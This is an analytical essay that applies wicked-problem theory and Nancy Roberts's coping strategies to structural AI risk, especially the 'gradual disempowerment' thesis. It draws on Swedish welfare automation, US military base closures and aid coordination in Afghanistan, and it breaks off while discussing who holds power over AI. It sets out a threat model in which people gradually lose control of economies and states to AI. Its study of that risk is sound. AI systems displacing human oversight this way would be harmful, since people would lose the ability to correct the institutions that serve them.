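# Coping with wicked problems: strategies and partial taming applied to structural AI risk

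## Wicked problems and the gradual loss of human influence to AI

A wicked problem is a social problem, such as poverty or crime, with no agreed definition, no final solution and no safe way to experiment. The term comes from Horst Rittel, who taught design at the University of California, Berkeley, and Melvin Webber, who taught city planning there. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they used it to explain why professions that had succeeded with sewers and paved streets were failing with poverty and schools. The idea also fits what researchers call gradual disempowerment, a newer worry that people may lose influence over the economy, culture and the state a little at a time as AI takes over work and decisions that used to need them. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and some doubt that it would be a disaster.

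### Tame and wicked problems

The opposite of a wicked problem is a tame one. Rittel and Webber's examples were solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. A tame problem can be very hard, but everyone agrees on what the task is and can tell when somebody has done it. In Rittel and Webber's view, nearly all public policy questions lack both features, even ordinary ones such as where to put a freeway or how high to set a tax rate. They called their own contrast a cartoon, so there is no reason to expect every problem to fall cleanly on one side. They used "wicked" roughly as a doctor uses "malignant", not to mean morally bad.

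Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems, four of which matter most for AI. The most fundamental is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. If poverty means low income, for example, its cause might be a weak regional economy or a lack of skills among workers. If workers lack skills, the problem lies somewhere in the schools. If poor health keeps people out of work, it lies in the health services. Each diagnosis implies a remedy, so people who favour different remedies will describe different problems. More fact-finding may not bring them together, because the facts that seem relevant depend on the remedy each person has in mind.

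Rittel and Webber argued that an optimisation model used in planning can find the best option once somebody has set the range of options, the constraints and the measure of success. They considered setting these the wicked part, and very likely more important than finding the optimum.

Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. A chess player knows when a puzzle is solved, but a planner working on street crime could always do more, and stops because money, time or patience has run out. This is why Rittel and Webber say that societies never solve such problems and at best re-solve them over and over.

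Wicked problems also offer no chance to experiment without consequences. Nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then simply remove it, and an experimental school curriculum affects its pupils into adult life. Trying to undo a bad decision is another wicked problem. This property seems weaker than the others, since governments run pilots and towns can learn from one another. But pilots also affect real people, and their results may do little to settle the argument.

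Finally, every wicked problem can be considered a symptom of another. Street crime may be a symptom of poverty, permissiveness or too few opportunities, and each of these has its own causes, so there is no natural level at which to define the problem. Defining it narrowly makes it easier to act on, but success at that level can make the larger problem harder to solve. In Rittel and Webber's example, an office computerises its paperwork and becomes cheaper to run but harder to reorganise. They called it morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as though it were tame.

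### Structural risk from AI

Writers have often sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this sorting covers only the last step in a chain of causes, and draws a comparison with the railways of 1914. The trains ran as intended and no one misused them, but on one well-known reading of the First World War, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and this helped to start and widen a war that few of them wanted.

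Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a rough test for it. The cause of a danger is probably structural if the danger would have stayed about the same had one person involved, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, behaved better. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

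Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missiles, even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI.

Institutional pressures also shape the design of AI. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a person it had detected early enough to brake. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive. The death can rightly be called both an accident and a structural failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism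 Forum, allows a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries will be vague.

The vagueness has practical effects. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the nearest category is "systemic risks", meaning those that come from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the report notes that its categories overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, does not design its list of risks to cover structural ones. This is understandable, because an auditor can inspect a company's security, but no single company is responsible for the gradual loss of human influence.

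### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed account of a structural risk from AI. They start from the fact that economies, cultures and states, despite their cruelties, broadly give people what they want. They call this "alignment", a word AI researchers more often apply to individual AI systems, and ask what maintains it.

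People keep social systems serving their interests partly through explicit control, by voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. The rest is implicit alignment, which exists because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, hauliers and baristas, mostly working for their own gain, keep a long supply chain going. That person has money to spend mainly because they can do work that others will pay for. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Production therefore caters largely to people whose labour it depends on.

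States depend on people in a similar way. A government funded by taxes has reason to want educated and productive citizens. Soldiers and police, whom even a dictator needs, come from the population and can refuse an order, and officials apply rules with some judgement. Culture has had a cruder safeguard. Beliefs and customs need people to hold them, so a custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

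AI could remove the need for people in all of these roles. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose ground to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Governments have a further reason to replace people, because software they control does not build its own power base or refuse orders on moral grounds. Elections and consumer choice would survive, but voters would have less leverage over a state that no longer depends on their taxes, and consumers without wages would have less to spend. Where a market or a state already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more efficiently than people did. Losing influence in one area would also weaken it in others, because economic power buys political influence and both shape culture.

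None of this requires an AI system to deceive anybody or to seize power. Each machine could do just what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food in an economy that serves other purposes, and in the extreme case humanity may die out.

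The argument depends mainly on the step from "the state or the economy no longer needs people" to "it stops serving them". The best historical support for this step is an analogy with the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and has less reason to answer to the citizens it does not tax. However, such states still need human soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues observe that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This helps explain why people overlook it, but it also means that nobody can directly check how much it does to keep institutions serving people.

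The thesis has nonetheless reached machine-learning researchers, through *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) at one of the field's main conferences, and a general audience, through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* in October 2026. Criticism includes *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which questions the mechanisms behind such gradual scenarios. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the problem potentially very important but lists reasons to doubt that it is pressing: capable AI might help people deal with it, the damage without scheming machines might fall well short of catastrophe, there may be no good solutions to work on, or the outcome might be acceptable. People could flourish in a society that benevolent AI systems run for them, or could decide that they are happy to hand over the future.

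Better forecasting could, in principle, settle the first two doubts but not the last, which is a disagreement about what counts as a loss. In this respect, gradual disempowerment fits Rittel and Webber's description of a wicked problem, because how people define the problem depends on what they think humans need influence for.

### A welfare office that automates its decisions

The disagreement is easier to see in a single office. Trelleborg, a city of about 40,000 in the far south of Sweden, was the country's first municipality to let software decide applications for financial aid. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020) describes the procedure. First-time applicants meet a caseworker, then must reapply every month. If they reapply online, a program compares their income and expenses with the previous month's, checks records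 from seven agencies, and approves or rejects the application. If their situation has changed significantly, the program passes the file to a caseworker instead. The software handled about one reapplication in three, each in less than a minute, where a decision could previously take two days. It followed fixed rules and was far simpler than current AI.

In the city's view, the problem was paperwork, and automation solved it. In the OECD's *New ways of providing social support through process automation*, the municipality reports that handling time fell from ten days to one and says staff will have more time to help people find work.

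But when Kungsbacka, another Swedish town, adopted the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, most of them for good. According to their union's local representative, they doubted that automated decisions were legal and objected to moving financial aid from the social services department to the department of work, where staff focused on getting parents into jobs might miss trouble with the children. Kungsbacka had still not switched on full automation by early 2020, so the walkout was at least as much about the reorganisation as about the software.

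Lupita Svensson, a researcher at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that decisions on aid had been drifting from individual judgement towards general rules for 20 years, and that turning the law into code made the change plain. On her account, the software is a symptom of that change. Simon Vinge, chief economist at a union for professionals, was worried about secrecy and wanted to know what leads to a refusal. A journalist won access in court to the code, which had 136,000 lines in 127 files, but Vinge thought it explained nothing. The files also exposed the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, which was probably the easiest part of the affair to define and the only part no one would defend.

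The available data do not decide between these views. *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) examined 800 cases from four Swedish municipalities, half from before the arrival of such software and half from after. Assessments were far less generous afterwards, particularly for requests outside the national benefit standard, yet use of the software had no significant relation to the outcomes. Opponents of automation can cite the timing, while defenders can cite the lack of a significant relation. A wish to spend less may also have led to both the software and the stricter assessments, which a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out. Trelleborg reported that its payments had fallen, which is welcome if people found jobs but not if they gave up applying.

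According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, caseworkers' discretion matters because it helps tie a state to the people it governs. Trelleborg removed only some of that discretion. Caseworkers still met every new applicant and decided two in three reapplications, and the city could fairly say that it had freed them for more human contact. One town cannot show whether the thesis is true, because the thesis concerns what happens when most offices do the same and the software no longer needs to refer hard cases to caseworkers.

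New Zealand is now having a similar dispute. At the end of May 2026, its parliament hurried through a law that opens welfare benefits to automated decisions. The public servants' union, the Public Service Association, warned of "government by algorithm" in *Government Cuts* (2026) and criticised the government for cutting 8,700 jobs in the hope that AI would fill the gap. That August, news came out that the welfare ministry had wrongly suspended some people's payments. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the union blamed the job cuts and an earlier rushed law, and predicted bigger mistakes with more automation. By the union's own account, however, people had processed the earlier law change, so the episode is weak evidence against software. Neither the union, which has jobs to protect, nor a minister who defends the cuts is neutral about where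 the fault lies.

If everyone has to agree on the problem before anyone acts, offices will keep automating in the meantime. How can people act on a problem whose definition they dispute and which they cannot expect to solve for good? Can they tame parts of it by isolating quantities such as the rate of wrongful refusals or the share of decisions a person still makes, and agreeing on how to measure them?

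## Roberts's three strategies: authority, competition and collaboration

How people act on disputed problems depends largely on who holds power. In *Wicked Problems and Network Approaches to Resolution*, Nancy Roberts (2000) described three coping strategies, meaning ways of acting on a wicked problem without claiming to solve it. In an authoritative strategy, a few people define the problem and decide what to do. In a competitive strategy, rivals fight for the right to do so. In a collaborative strategy, the parties work out the problem and the response together. Roberts, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, was writing for public managers. She thought collaboration was the least understood of the three and gave it most of the paper.

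### Choosing a strategy

Roberts begins by asking how much conflict there is and what it is about. She calls a problem simple when people agree on both the problem and the solution. For example, machinists with a broken machine agree on what is wrong and how to fix it. A problem is complex when people agree on what it is but not on what to do. A town may agree, based on test scores, that its pupils are not learning, but disagree about whether to spend more money, hire better teachers, help families at home or issue school vouchers.

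A problem is wicked when people agree on neither the problem nor its solution. Roberts's example is a rural community short of water. Wealthy city people are buying second homes there, developers want more golf courses, and local people drive further and further to reach jobs and housing they can afford. One resident might see a housing problem, another a transport problem and another too much growth. Officials start saving water one year and stop when the weather changes. Housing is the main issue until the economy turns down, and then jobs are.

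Rittel and Webber gave wicked problems ten properties, but Roberts's model sorts problems by conflict alone. This makes the model easier to use, but it has the awkward consequence that a problem stops being wicked when the dissenters give up, even if nothing else has changed.

For wicked problems, Roberts asks two more questions. The first is whether power is dispersed among the parties. If a few of them hold it, they can use an authoritative strategy. If many hold it, the second question is whether power is contested, meaning that the parties struggle for power in their dealings with one another. If it is, they can use competitive strategies, and if not, collaborative ones.

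In the rural community, a county board with firm control of land and water might simply decide. If developers, newcomers and long-standing residents can all block one another and are doing so, they are already competing. If they have that power but are not using it against each other, they could collaborate. "Contested" therefore has to mean more than disagreement, since the parties to a wicked problem disagree by definition but may not be trying to overpower one another.

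### Authority

An authoritative strategy gives the problem to a few people, and everyone else agrees to abide by their decisions. Their authority may come from expertise, rank, information or the ability to coerce. Roberts calls this "taming" because having fewer decision-makers reduces conflict. This differs from taming in the sense of isolating a measurable part of a problem. Her examples include a chief executive who settles a dispute over the company's direction, and the Federal Reserve, which sets US interest rates when economic signals are hard to read.

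Fewer people can decide faster and with less quarrelling, and specialists can use their knowledge without stopping to explain the finer points to everyone else. But the strategy works only if the losing side accepts the decision. Roberts also cited the Supreme Court's role in disputes over reproductive rights. Opponents of the Court's 1973 abortion ruling never accepted it and fought it for half a century, and in 2022 the Court overturned it and left the question to legislatures.

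Authorities can also be wrong about the problem as well as the solution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built a model to estimate how many people would die from arsenic from a smelter in Tacoma, Washington. Local residents pointed out that the model made false assumptions about the terrain. It also left out the effect on jobs if the plant closed. Leaving out jobs seemed reasonable to the agency's analysts because their mandate was pollution, but the residents had to live with both the arsenic and the possible closure. Roberts also worries that citizens who leave problems to experts lose the chance to learn about them, which matters in a democracy.

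Military base closures are the best-documented example. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) gives the history. A 1977 law required the Defense Department to carry out long assessments before closing a major base, and opponents could challenge these in court. For about a decade the department could close almost no major bases. In 1988 Congress adopted a different process, which it repeated in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005.

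In the later rounds, the Secretary of Defense drew up a list of bases to close or reorganise, and Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked the data. An independent commission held open hearings, visited bases and could change the list. The president could accept the commission's list or send it back, but could not accept or reject individual bases. Congress then had 45 days to reject the whole list, and if it did nothing the closures went ahead.

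The last two rules explain much of why the process worked. A senator who wanted to save one base had to persuade Congress to throw out every closure on the list, and most colleagues had no reason to do that. A member could also vote against the list, lose, and tell voters at home that they had tried. Congress had given up less power than Roberts's short description suggests, since both it and the president kept a veto, but Congress's veto had become hard to use.

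The process succeeded in closing bases, and the Defense Department has estimated that the five rounds together save $12 billion a year. GAO has repeatedly criticised the department's figures. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025) adjusts them for inflation, environmental clean-up and other weaknesses, and estimates savings of $13.8 billion a year. The group campaigns against wasteful spending and favours closures, but it did try to correct the known faults.

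The 2005 round went less well. According to GAO's *Military Bases* (2005), the department sent the commission 222 recommendations involving 837 actions and expected to save nearly $50 billion over 20 years. One-time costs then rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mainly because of extra construction. GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) attributes part of the trouble to the department underestimating what many of its recommendations would require. The commission also rejected some proposed closures. PBS (2005) reported that it voted to keep a submarine base in Connecticut and an army depot in Texas after local politicians had fought for them. It may have been correcting the department's mistakes or giving way to pressure. One commissioner voted against keeping the submarine base because closing it would have saved so much.

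People also disagreed about what the 2005 round was for. The commission wrote that earlier rounds explicitly aimed to save money and shrink the forces after the Cold War. By Roberts's definitions, choosing bases in those years looks more like a complex problem than a wicked one, because people mainly disagreed about which bases to close. In 2005 several Defense Department witnesses said that many of the proposals were meant to transform the military, and some of these would never pay for themselves. GAO's *Military Bases* (2018) found that the department had generally not measured whether it met any of its goals, and the department declined to plan such measures for a future round. By 2019 Congress was regularly writing bans on another round into its defence bills, even though the department estimated that 19% of its infrastructure was surplus.

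### Competition

In a competitive strategy, each side assumes it will lose if its opponents win the right to define the problem. Roberts's extreme case is war. In the 1930s, Japan wanted oil and expanded into the Pacific. The United States saw a threat and tried to limit the expansion, which Japan saw as a threat. Elections, lawsuits and markets are milder forms of competition.

A competitor who keeps winning can gain enough power to stop competing. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built up the US Navy's nuclear programme, outlasted rival technical experts over many years until few people dared to question him. Roberts says Rickover tamed his wicked problem by moving from a competitive to an authoritative strategy.

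Roberts sees several advantages in competition. It pushes rivals to look for new ideas, and she suggested in 2000 that hydrogen fuel cells, a product of competition between energy firms, might have resolved the pollution caused by petrol. Fuel cells have not done so yet, so an invention that looks like a solution may be only another option to argue about. Competition can also prevent a bad decision. If a democracy has no clear agreement on a problem, standing still may be better than moving in a direction that half the country rejects, and the framers of the US constitution designed the system on that assumption. Finally, competition keeps power moving from one group to another. Rickover's career counts against this last advantage, because he won so often that the competition ended.

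The usual failure is deadlock, where the parties have enough power to block each other but not enough to act. Parties in Oakland, California, fought for years over plans to dredge the harbour for larger container ships, and spent enormous sums on litigation and official reviews. Los Angeles meanwhile set up a forum of cities and agencies to cooperate on expanding its own port, and took business that Oakland could not handle. The two ports differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Oakland's losses were real. After an earthquake, people in the same city could not agree on how to repair a damaged freeway, and the delay cost an estimated $23 million a year in extra travel and fuel. Roberts attributes thousands of deaths from AIDS to a similar failure to agree on a response. Deadlock also left the Defense Department barely able to close a base for a decade.

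Winning does not always end the fight either. Roberts (2018), in *Wicked Problem Territory and the Design Strategy*, added that losers often wait for a chance to resume it, and gave the war in Afghanistan as her example. In 2021 the Taliban, whom American forces had driven from power in 2001, retook Kabul.

### Collaboration

Collaborating parties expect to achieve more together than separately, and they look for an outcome that leaves all of them better off. Firms in a research consortium share the cost of expensive technology, and members of a military alliance share the burden of defence. Collaboration takes time, because every extra party means more meetings and more people who have to agree, and the parties first have to settle whose procedures to follow. People who have spent their careers in a strict hierarchy may also lack the skills to collaborate. In the worst case, talking hardens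 the parties' positions and makes a later agreement less likely.

Roberts's main evidence is a project she took part in. In 1997 Afghanistan had been at war for nearly two decades and had no government that controlled the whole country. United Nations agencies, donor governments and charities were providing aid, but none could give orders to the rest. They worked separately and often duplicated one another's efforts while their funds shrank. They also disagreed about basic aims. Some wanted aid to depend on the Taliban changing its policy towards women, while others argued that women would be worse off without the aid.

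The UN decided to try a "strategic framework", a common set of principles and policies to guide everyone's work. A workshop would bring together the organisations working in the country, and a mission team of experts would then turn the results into a document for approval in New York.

The preparations went badly. The organisers had meant to pick a country where the fighting had stopped, but they chose Afghanistan because they expected the war there to end soon and the team was available only for a short time. They had to move the workshop to Islamabad, in Pakistan, for safety. Participants heard about it only a week beforehand, and the UN's own coordinator for Afghanistan did not come. The organisers expected 30 to 40 people, but more than 80 came, from UN agencies, donor countries, Afghan and international charities and the Red Cross movement.

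Roberts designed and ran the workshop, largely improvising. The ground rules barred speeches and gave everyone equal standing. Small groups chose their own leaders, and participants decided by consensus, except when they ranked issues by personal priority. They listed 247 issues, sorted them into 25 categories and chose 14 to work on, and small groups then wrote a strategy and action plan for each. The argument over the Taliban's treatment of women threatened to split the meeting, so those who cared most about it met at lunch and in the evenings while the rest of the work continued.

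Then the mission team took over, and collaboration broke down. Its members included economists, historians, political scientists and managers. Some had not attended the workshop, and others had only observed it. They could not agree on who should do what, or even on what a framework was. They split the document into topics, gave each topic to the members who knew most about it, and left the team leader to join the parts. The redrafting was painful and took months, and when Roberts last heard, the policy makers in New York had still not met to approve the document.

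The people in the field did better. They kept meeting through the next year and set up a board of UN staff, donors and charities to oversee aid in five regions. They agreed that the regional groups would fund only work that supported the common effort, and agreed in principle to monitor it jointly.

Roberts attributes the failure to the experts' attempt to impose an authoritative strategy on a collaborative one. They assumed they could take the workshop's output away and, in a few weeks, reconcile conflicts that had been building for years. But several organisations held power, and none had agreed to defer to the team. She therefore warns against handing a wicked problem to experts to tame when power is dispersed. Her explanation is plausible, though poor preparation could also account for much of the failure. The team leader had spent most of the available time winning support for the project,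 and the members first met a few days before the workshop, or later. A single case cannot show whether a well-prepared team would have failed too.

Roberts also argues that people must "fail into collaboration". In her view, they accept its drawbacks only after they have seen authority and competition fail, especially if they come from cultures that admire taking charge. When she asked workshop participants why they had come, many described failed aid projects they had witnessed. Those experiences may well explain why tired and sceptical people gave the workshop a chance. The evidence for a general rule is weaker, because she did not compare the participants with people who had seen the same failures and stayed away.

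She also advises getting "the whole system in the room", so that each party can learn what the others know. In Islamabad the system was the aid system, and the groups she lists do not include the Taliban or the forces fighting them. The workshop could therefore improve the coordination of aid but do little about the war. She reports new relationships and procedures as successes, but has no figures on whether Afghans received better help. Finally, she advises beginning without waiting for ideal conditions, which will probably never come in a crisis, and letting the participants shape the process.

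### What participation achieves

Broader evidence on collaboration comes from environmental decisions. Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, analysed 303 public decisions in 23 democracies. These included permits, plans and policies, mostly on land use, wildlife and fresh water, and ranged from those that involved the public heavily to those that hardly did. Three researchers independently scored each decision from published case studies, and the team averaged their scores, which agreed reasonably well.

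They rated how good each decision was for the environment on a scale from −4, the worst conceivable result, to 4, the best, with 0 meaning that things would go on as before. A plan to restore a short stretch of the River Brent in London, which engineers had confined to a concrete channel, scored 2.6. It was a clear improvement but left the rest of the river alone.

The researchers split participation into three parts: who takes part, how intensively they talk, and how much power they have over the decision. Participants' power over the decision was the most stable predictor of strong environmental decisions across all the cases. More intensive communication went with better decisions on conservation but not on environmental health. These results held after the researchers controlled for what the public agency in charge wanted. This matters because an agency that already favours a green outcome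 may invite the public in to help it get one.

The type of problem matters too. Rose and colleagues compared 131 cases with long-lasting consequences, such as dams and nuclear waste, with 172 shorter-term ones. Deliberation, meaning reasoned exchange in which people listen and learn before deciding, made a difference for the long-lasting problems, but including environmental and business interests did not. For the shorter-term problems, including those interests made a difference and deliberation did not. This gives some support to Roberts, who wanted parties to talk things through rather than bargain, and who wrote about problems that tend to last. The typical gains were modest, however, averaging 0.70 on the scale for the long-term cases and 0.96 for the others. Jager, Challies and colleagues, from the same research group, qualified the title of their conference paper, *Participation improves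 environmental governance*, with "but not always".

The evidence supports her account of why collaboration works less well. Roberts says that the real work on a wicked problem is learning together. When Newig, Jager and colleagues tested several measures of learning alongside features of the process and its context, none had a significant effect on environmental outcomes. Kochskämper (2021), in *Understanding Learning in Water Governance*, examined eight cases of water planning in three European countries. Participants came to understand the issues better, as individuals and as groups, but this hardly affected how effective the plans were. She suggests that learning may matter indirectly, for example by motivating people to take part. So far, giving participants a real say seems to improve outcomes more than increasing their understanding does.

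All these studies measure success by environmental outcomes, but the parties to a wicked problem would argue about what counts as success. The residents of Tacoma would have wanted jobs counted as well. Participants who cared more about the environment also tended to produce greener decisions, so the measured effect may come partly from giving power to people who share the researchers' measure of success. And 95% of the cases were regional or local, in stable democracies, so they are a poor guide to what would happen among governments or in a country at war.

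### Who can act and who succeeds

Roberts says that authoritative strategies "can be employed" when a few people hold power, and she uses similar wording for competition and collaboration. These conditions identify who is able to act but don't guarantee a good outcome. The EPA, for example, had authority in Tacoma and still got the terrain wrong.

The model implies one prediction about failure, that experts will not succeed if they decide for parties that have not agreed to defer to them. The Afghan framework fits this prediction, but it is not an independent test because Roberts presented the model and the case in the same paper.

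Even as a description of who can act, Roberts's model needs to allow for parties changing how power is distributed. Before 1988, power over American military bases was divided between Congress and the executive, and each could frustrate the other. On Roberts's diagram, that leads to competition. Instead, they delegated some of their power to a commission on terms both accepted, until Congress stopped doing so after the costly 2005 round of base closures. The model is therefore more useful to a manager than it first appears, because who holds power may be negotiable.

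Explaining the choice of strategy by the distribution of power also risks circular reasoning. In discussing Afghanistan, Roberts says that authority needs power to be uncontested as well as concentrated, a condition the diagram omits. She also remarks that rivalry among the aid agencies could have been fierce if something had set it off, so whether power is contested may change during a single meeting. Afterwards it is easy to say that the parties collaborated because nobody was contesting power, even though the collaboration may be the only evidence for that. A proper test would require judging the distribution of power beforehand and then checking whether strategies that did not match it failed more often. The environmental studies do not test this, because they compare more participation with less.

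### The 2018 revision

Roberts revised the scheme in 2018. She had come to doubt that wicked problems should be named at all, since calling poverty a wicked problem already means choosing a name for something whose definition people dispute. She now writes of "territories", which people create by how much they disagree, and plots conflict over the problem against conflict over the solution.

This gives four territories instead of the earlier model's three types. The simple and wicked territories are much as before, but there are now two complex ones. In the familiar one, people agree on the problem but argue about solutions. For example, once Americans had accepted that they were losing the space race, engineers argued over four ways of reaching the Moon. One was to fly there directly in a giant rocket. The plan that won was to send a small craft down from lunar orbit.

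In the other complex territory, people agree on a solution but disagree about what problem it solves. Roberts thinks this describes much of the US Congress, where members have different views of what is wrong with the country but nearly all agree that the answer includes spending money in their own districts. Members of a military coalition may likewise agree on how to deal with an aggressor without agreeing on what problem the aggressor poses.

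Problems can also move between territories. Smokers once thought of tobacco as a pleasure, not a problem. People then fought for a long time over whether it was harmful, and as the evidence mounted, the argument shifted to whether to tax, restrict or ban it. The problem of smallpox changed in a similar way over centuries, and the World Health Organization certified the disease's eradication in 1979. Both cases suggest that some problems stop being wicked because people learn more about them. But Roberts warns that agreement doesn't prove knowledge, since most people once agreed that the Sun went round the Earth.

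She also wanted to separate the type of problem from the strategy for dealing with it, and she criticizes other scholars for blurring the two. She replaces the earlier questions about power with a menu of strategies, giving the strengths and weaknesses of each. Her introduction lists four strategies and a fifth based on design, but her table has six. The table keeps authority, competition and collaboration, but separates taming from authority. Taming covers breaking a problem into smaller pieces, setting more modest goals and leaving out people who would disagree. The table also includes the expert's "rational-analytic" method, which cannot properly begin on a wicked problem because its first step is to state the problem.

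The design strategy starts from an open question, such as how to rebuild Afghanistan. A team studies the situation in depth, settles on a problem it thinks is central, and generates ideas. It then builds a prototype, which might be a service or organisation as well as an object, and tests it with the people it would affect. If they find it inadequate, the team goes back and tries again. The parties do not have to agree on a definition of the problem at the start, because the team's definition is provisional and they can react to the prototype.

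Roberts finds this approach attractive and has used it in her own work, including a project on the future of Norway's special forces. In her book *Design Strategy* (2023), she covers what she calls the "traditional strategies" in a single chapter and devotes most of the rest to design. The 2018 paper names several of her design projects but gives no results that could be used to compare design with the older strategies.

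Prototyping is also in tension with Rittel and Webber's claim that nobody can experiment on a wicked problem without consequences. A prototype keeps those consequences smaller than rebuilding a whole system at once would. But Roberts acknowledges that an idea that works in a small trial in one place may not work elsewhere.

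## The three strategies applied to AI's growing role in society

Roberts first asks how much conflict there is and what it is about. People disagree about whether gradual disempowerment will happen, whether it would be bad and what anyone could do about it.

### The dispute over the problem

The profile by 80,000 Hours describes how the process might look to the people involved. A financial firm beats its rivals because its AI trades better than people, and the rivals copy it. Politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers. At this stage the adopters are succeeding, so nobody feels disempowered. Later, a company's board might overrule its AI and see the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. Officials might find they no longer understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them. People notice only then that the systems are pursuing something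 slightly different from what is good for them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that hardly anyone in such stories fights back. All the feedback in them speeds the process up, and he thinks a realistic account also needs feedback that slows it down. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička suggests that professionals who lose their jobs to AI may organise better than earlier workers did, and he imagines a conflict between them and the people whose living depends on the AI industry. Whereas Kulveit and colleagues wrote of a "global and permanent" loss, he expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and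 the Chinese state controls its companies more tightly.

His "social singularity" is an upheaval that people bring about because they expect a decisive advance in AI. It could come before the advance and redirect or prevent it.

Jedlička's historical examples are good evidence that people resist new technology but weak evidence that they succeed. The looms and threshing machines stayed, and he accepts that revolts like these often had only short-lived effects. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent a revolution. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether people would object than about whether objecting would work once the state no longer needed human soldiers and taxpayers, and no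 historical case settles that question.

The doubts that 80,000 Hours lists also imply different priorities. Someone who expects capable AI to help people solve the problem has reason to focus on making individual AI systems safe. Someone who would be content in a society run well by benevolent machines has nothing to fix. Jedlička would presumably want governments to watch for unrest and compensate people who lose their work. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI, rules that require human oversight, and ways of measuring how much influence people still have. Because people agree on neither the problem nor the solution, gradual disempowerment is wicked by Roberts's definition.

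### Earlier uses of the label

Other writers had already called AI policy wicked, but with different dangers in mind. In *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, Gruetzemacher (2018) applied a stronger term, "super wicked", which Levin and colleagues had coined for climate change, to mass job automation, military AI and, above all, artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most mental work. A problem is super wicked if time is running out, no central authority exists, the people trying to end it are also causing it, and decision-makers prefer short-term benefits even when they know the long-term harm. These problems are also entangled. For example, widespread job losses might bring to power a government that abandons agreements on AI safety.

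Gruetzemacher recommended "dialogue mapping", in which a group builds a shared understanding of a problem by laying out questions and arguments. He wanted a digital platform that would let all of humanity take part. He also warned of path dependence, meaning that early policies tend to limit later ones. He disagreed with advice that most newcomers should stay out of the field until experts had clarified the questions.

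Doker (2025) concluded in *The Wicked Nature of AGI* that AGI has all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties. Doker also claims to be the first to apply the theory to AGI, which overlooks Gruetzemacher. Doker wants regulators to keep revising their rules, coordinate internationally, and set up "regulatory sandboxes", where they can try out rules under supervision before AGI arrives. Like Roberts's prototypes, sandboxes may be a poor guide to what happens outside them, particularly if AGI differs from the systems in the trial as much as Doker expects.

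Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, used "wicked" more narrowly, for the problem that researchers do not fully understand how AI models work or how to control them. He expected researchers to deal with this piecemeal and never perfectly, and proposed that private inspectors compete to certify AI companies. Of the three writers who used the label, one thus proposed an open dialogue, another flexible regulation and the third competing inspectors. The label describes how difficult a problem is, but the choice of strategy needs other grounds.

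### Who holds power

Roberts would look for those grounds in the distribution of power. Power over the making of advanced AI is fairly concentrated. Jedlička lists seven large American technology companies and a handful of others, backed by banks, investors and defence agencies, while in China the state is putting vast resources into AI research. Ball sees an advantage in this, because the government can use the law to keep track of a few large developers without greatly expanding its capacity.

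Power over the use of AI is much more dispersed. Thousands of employers and public offices decide whether a person or a program handles a job application or a benefit claim. Trelleborg could automate its own welfare office but had no say over anyone else's. In 2018 Gruetzemacher found no intergovernmental body concerned specifically with mass job automation, and thought that a country that regulated it would only hurt its own economy. Citizens can vote, strike, sue and boycott, but according to the disempowerment thesis these powers will weaken as institutions need people less.

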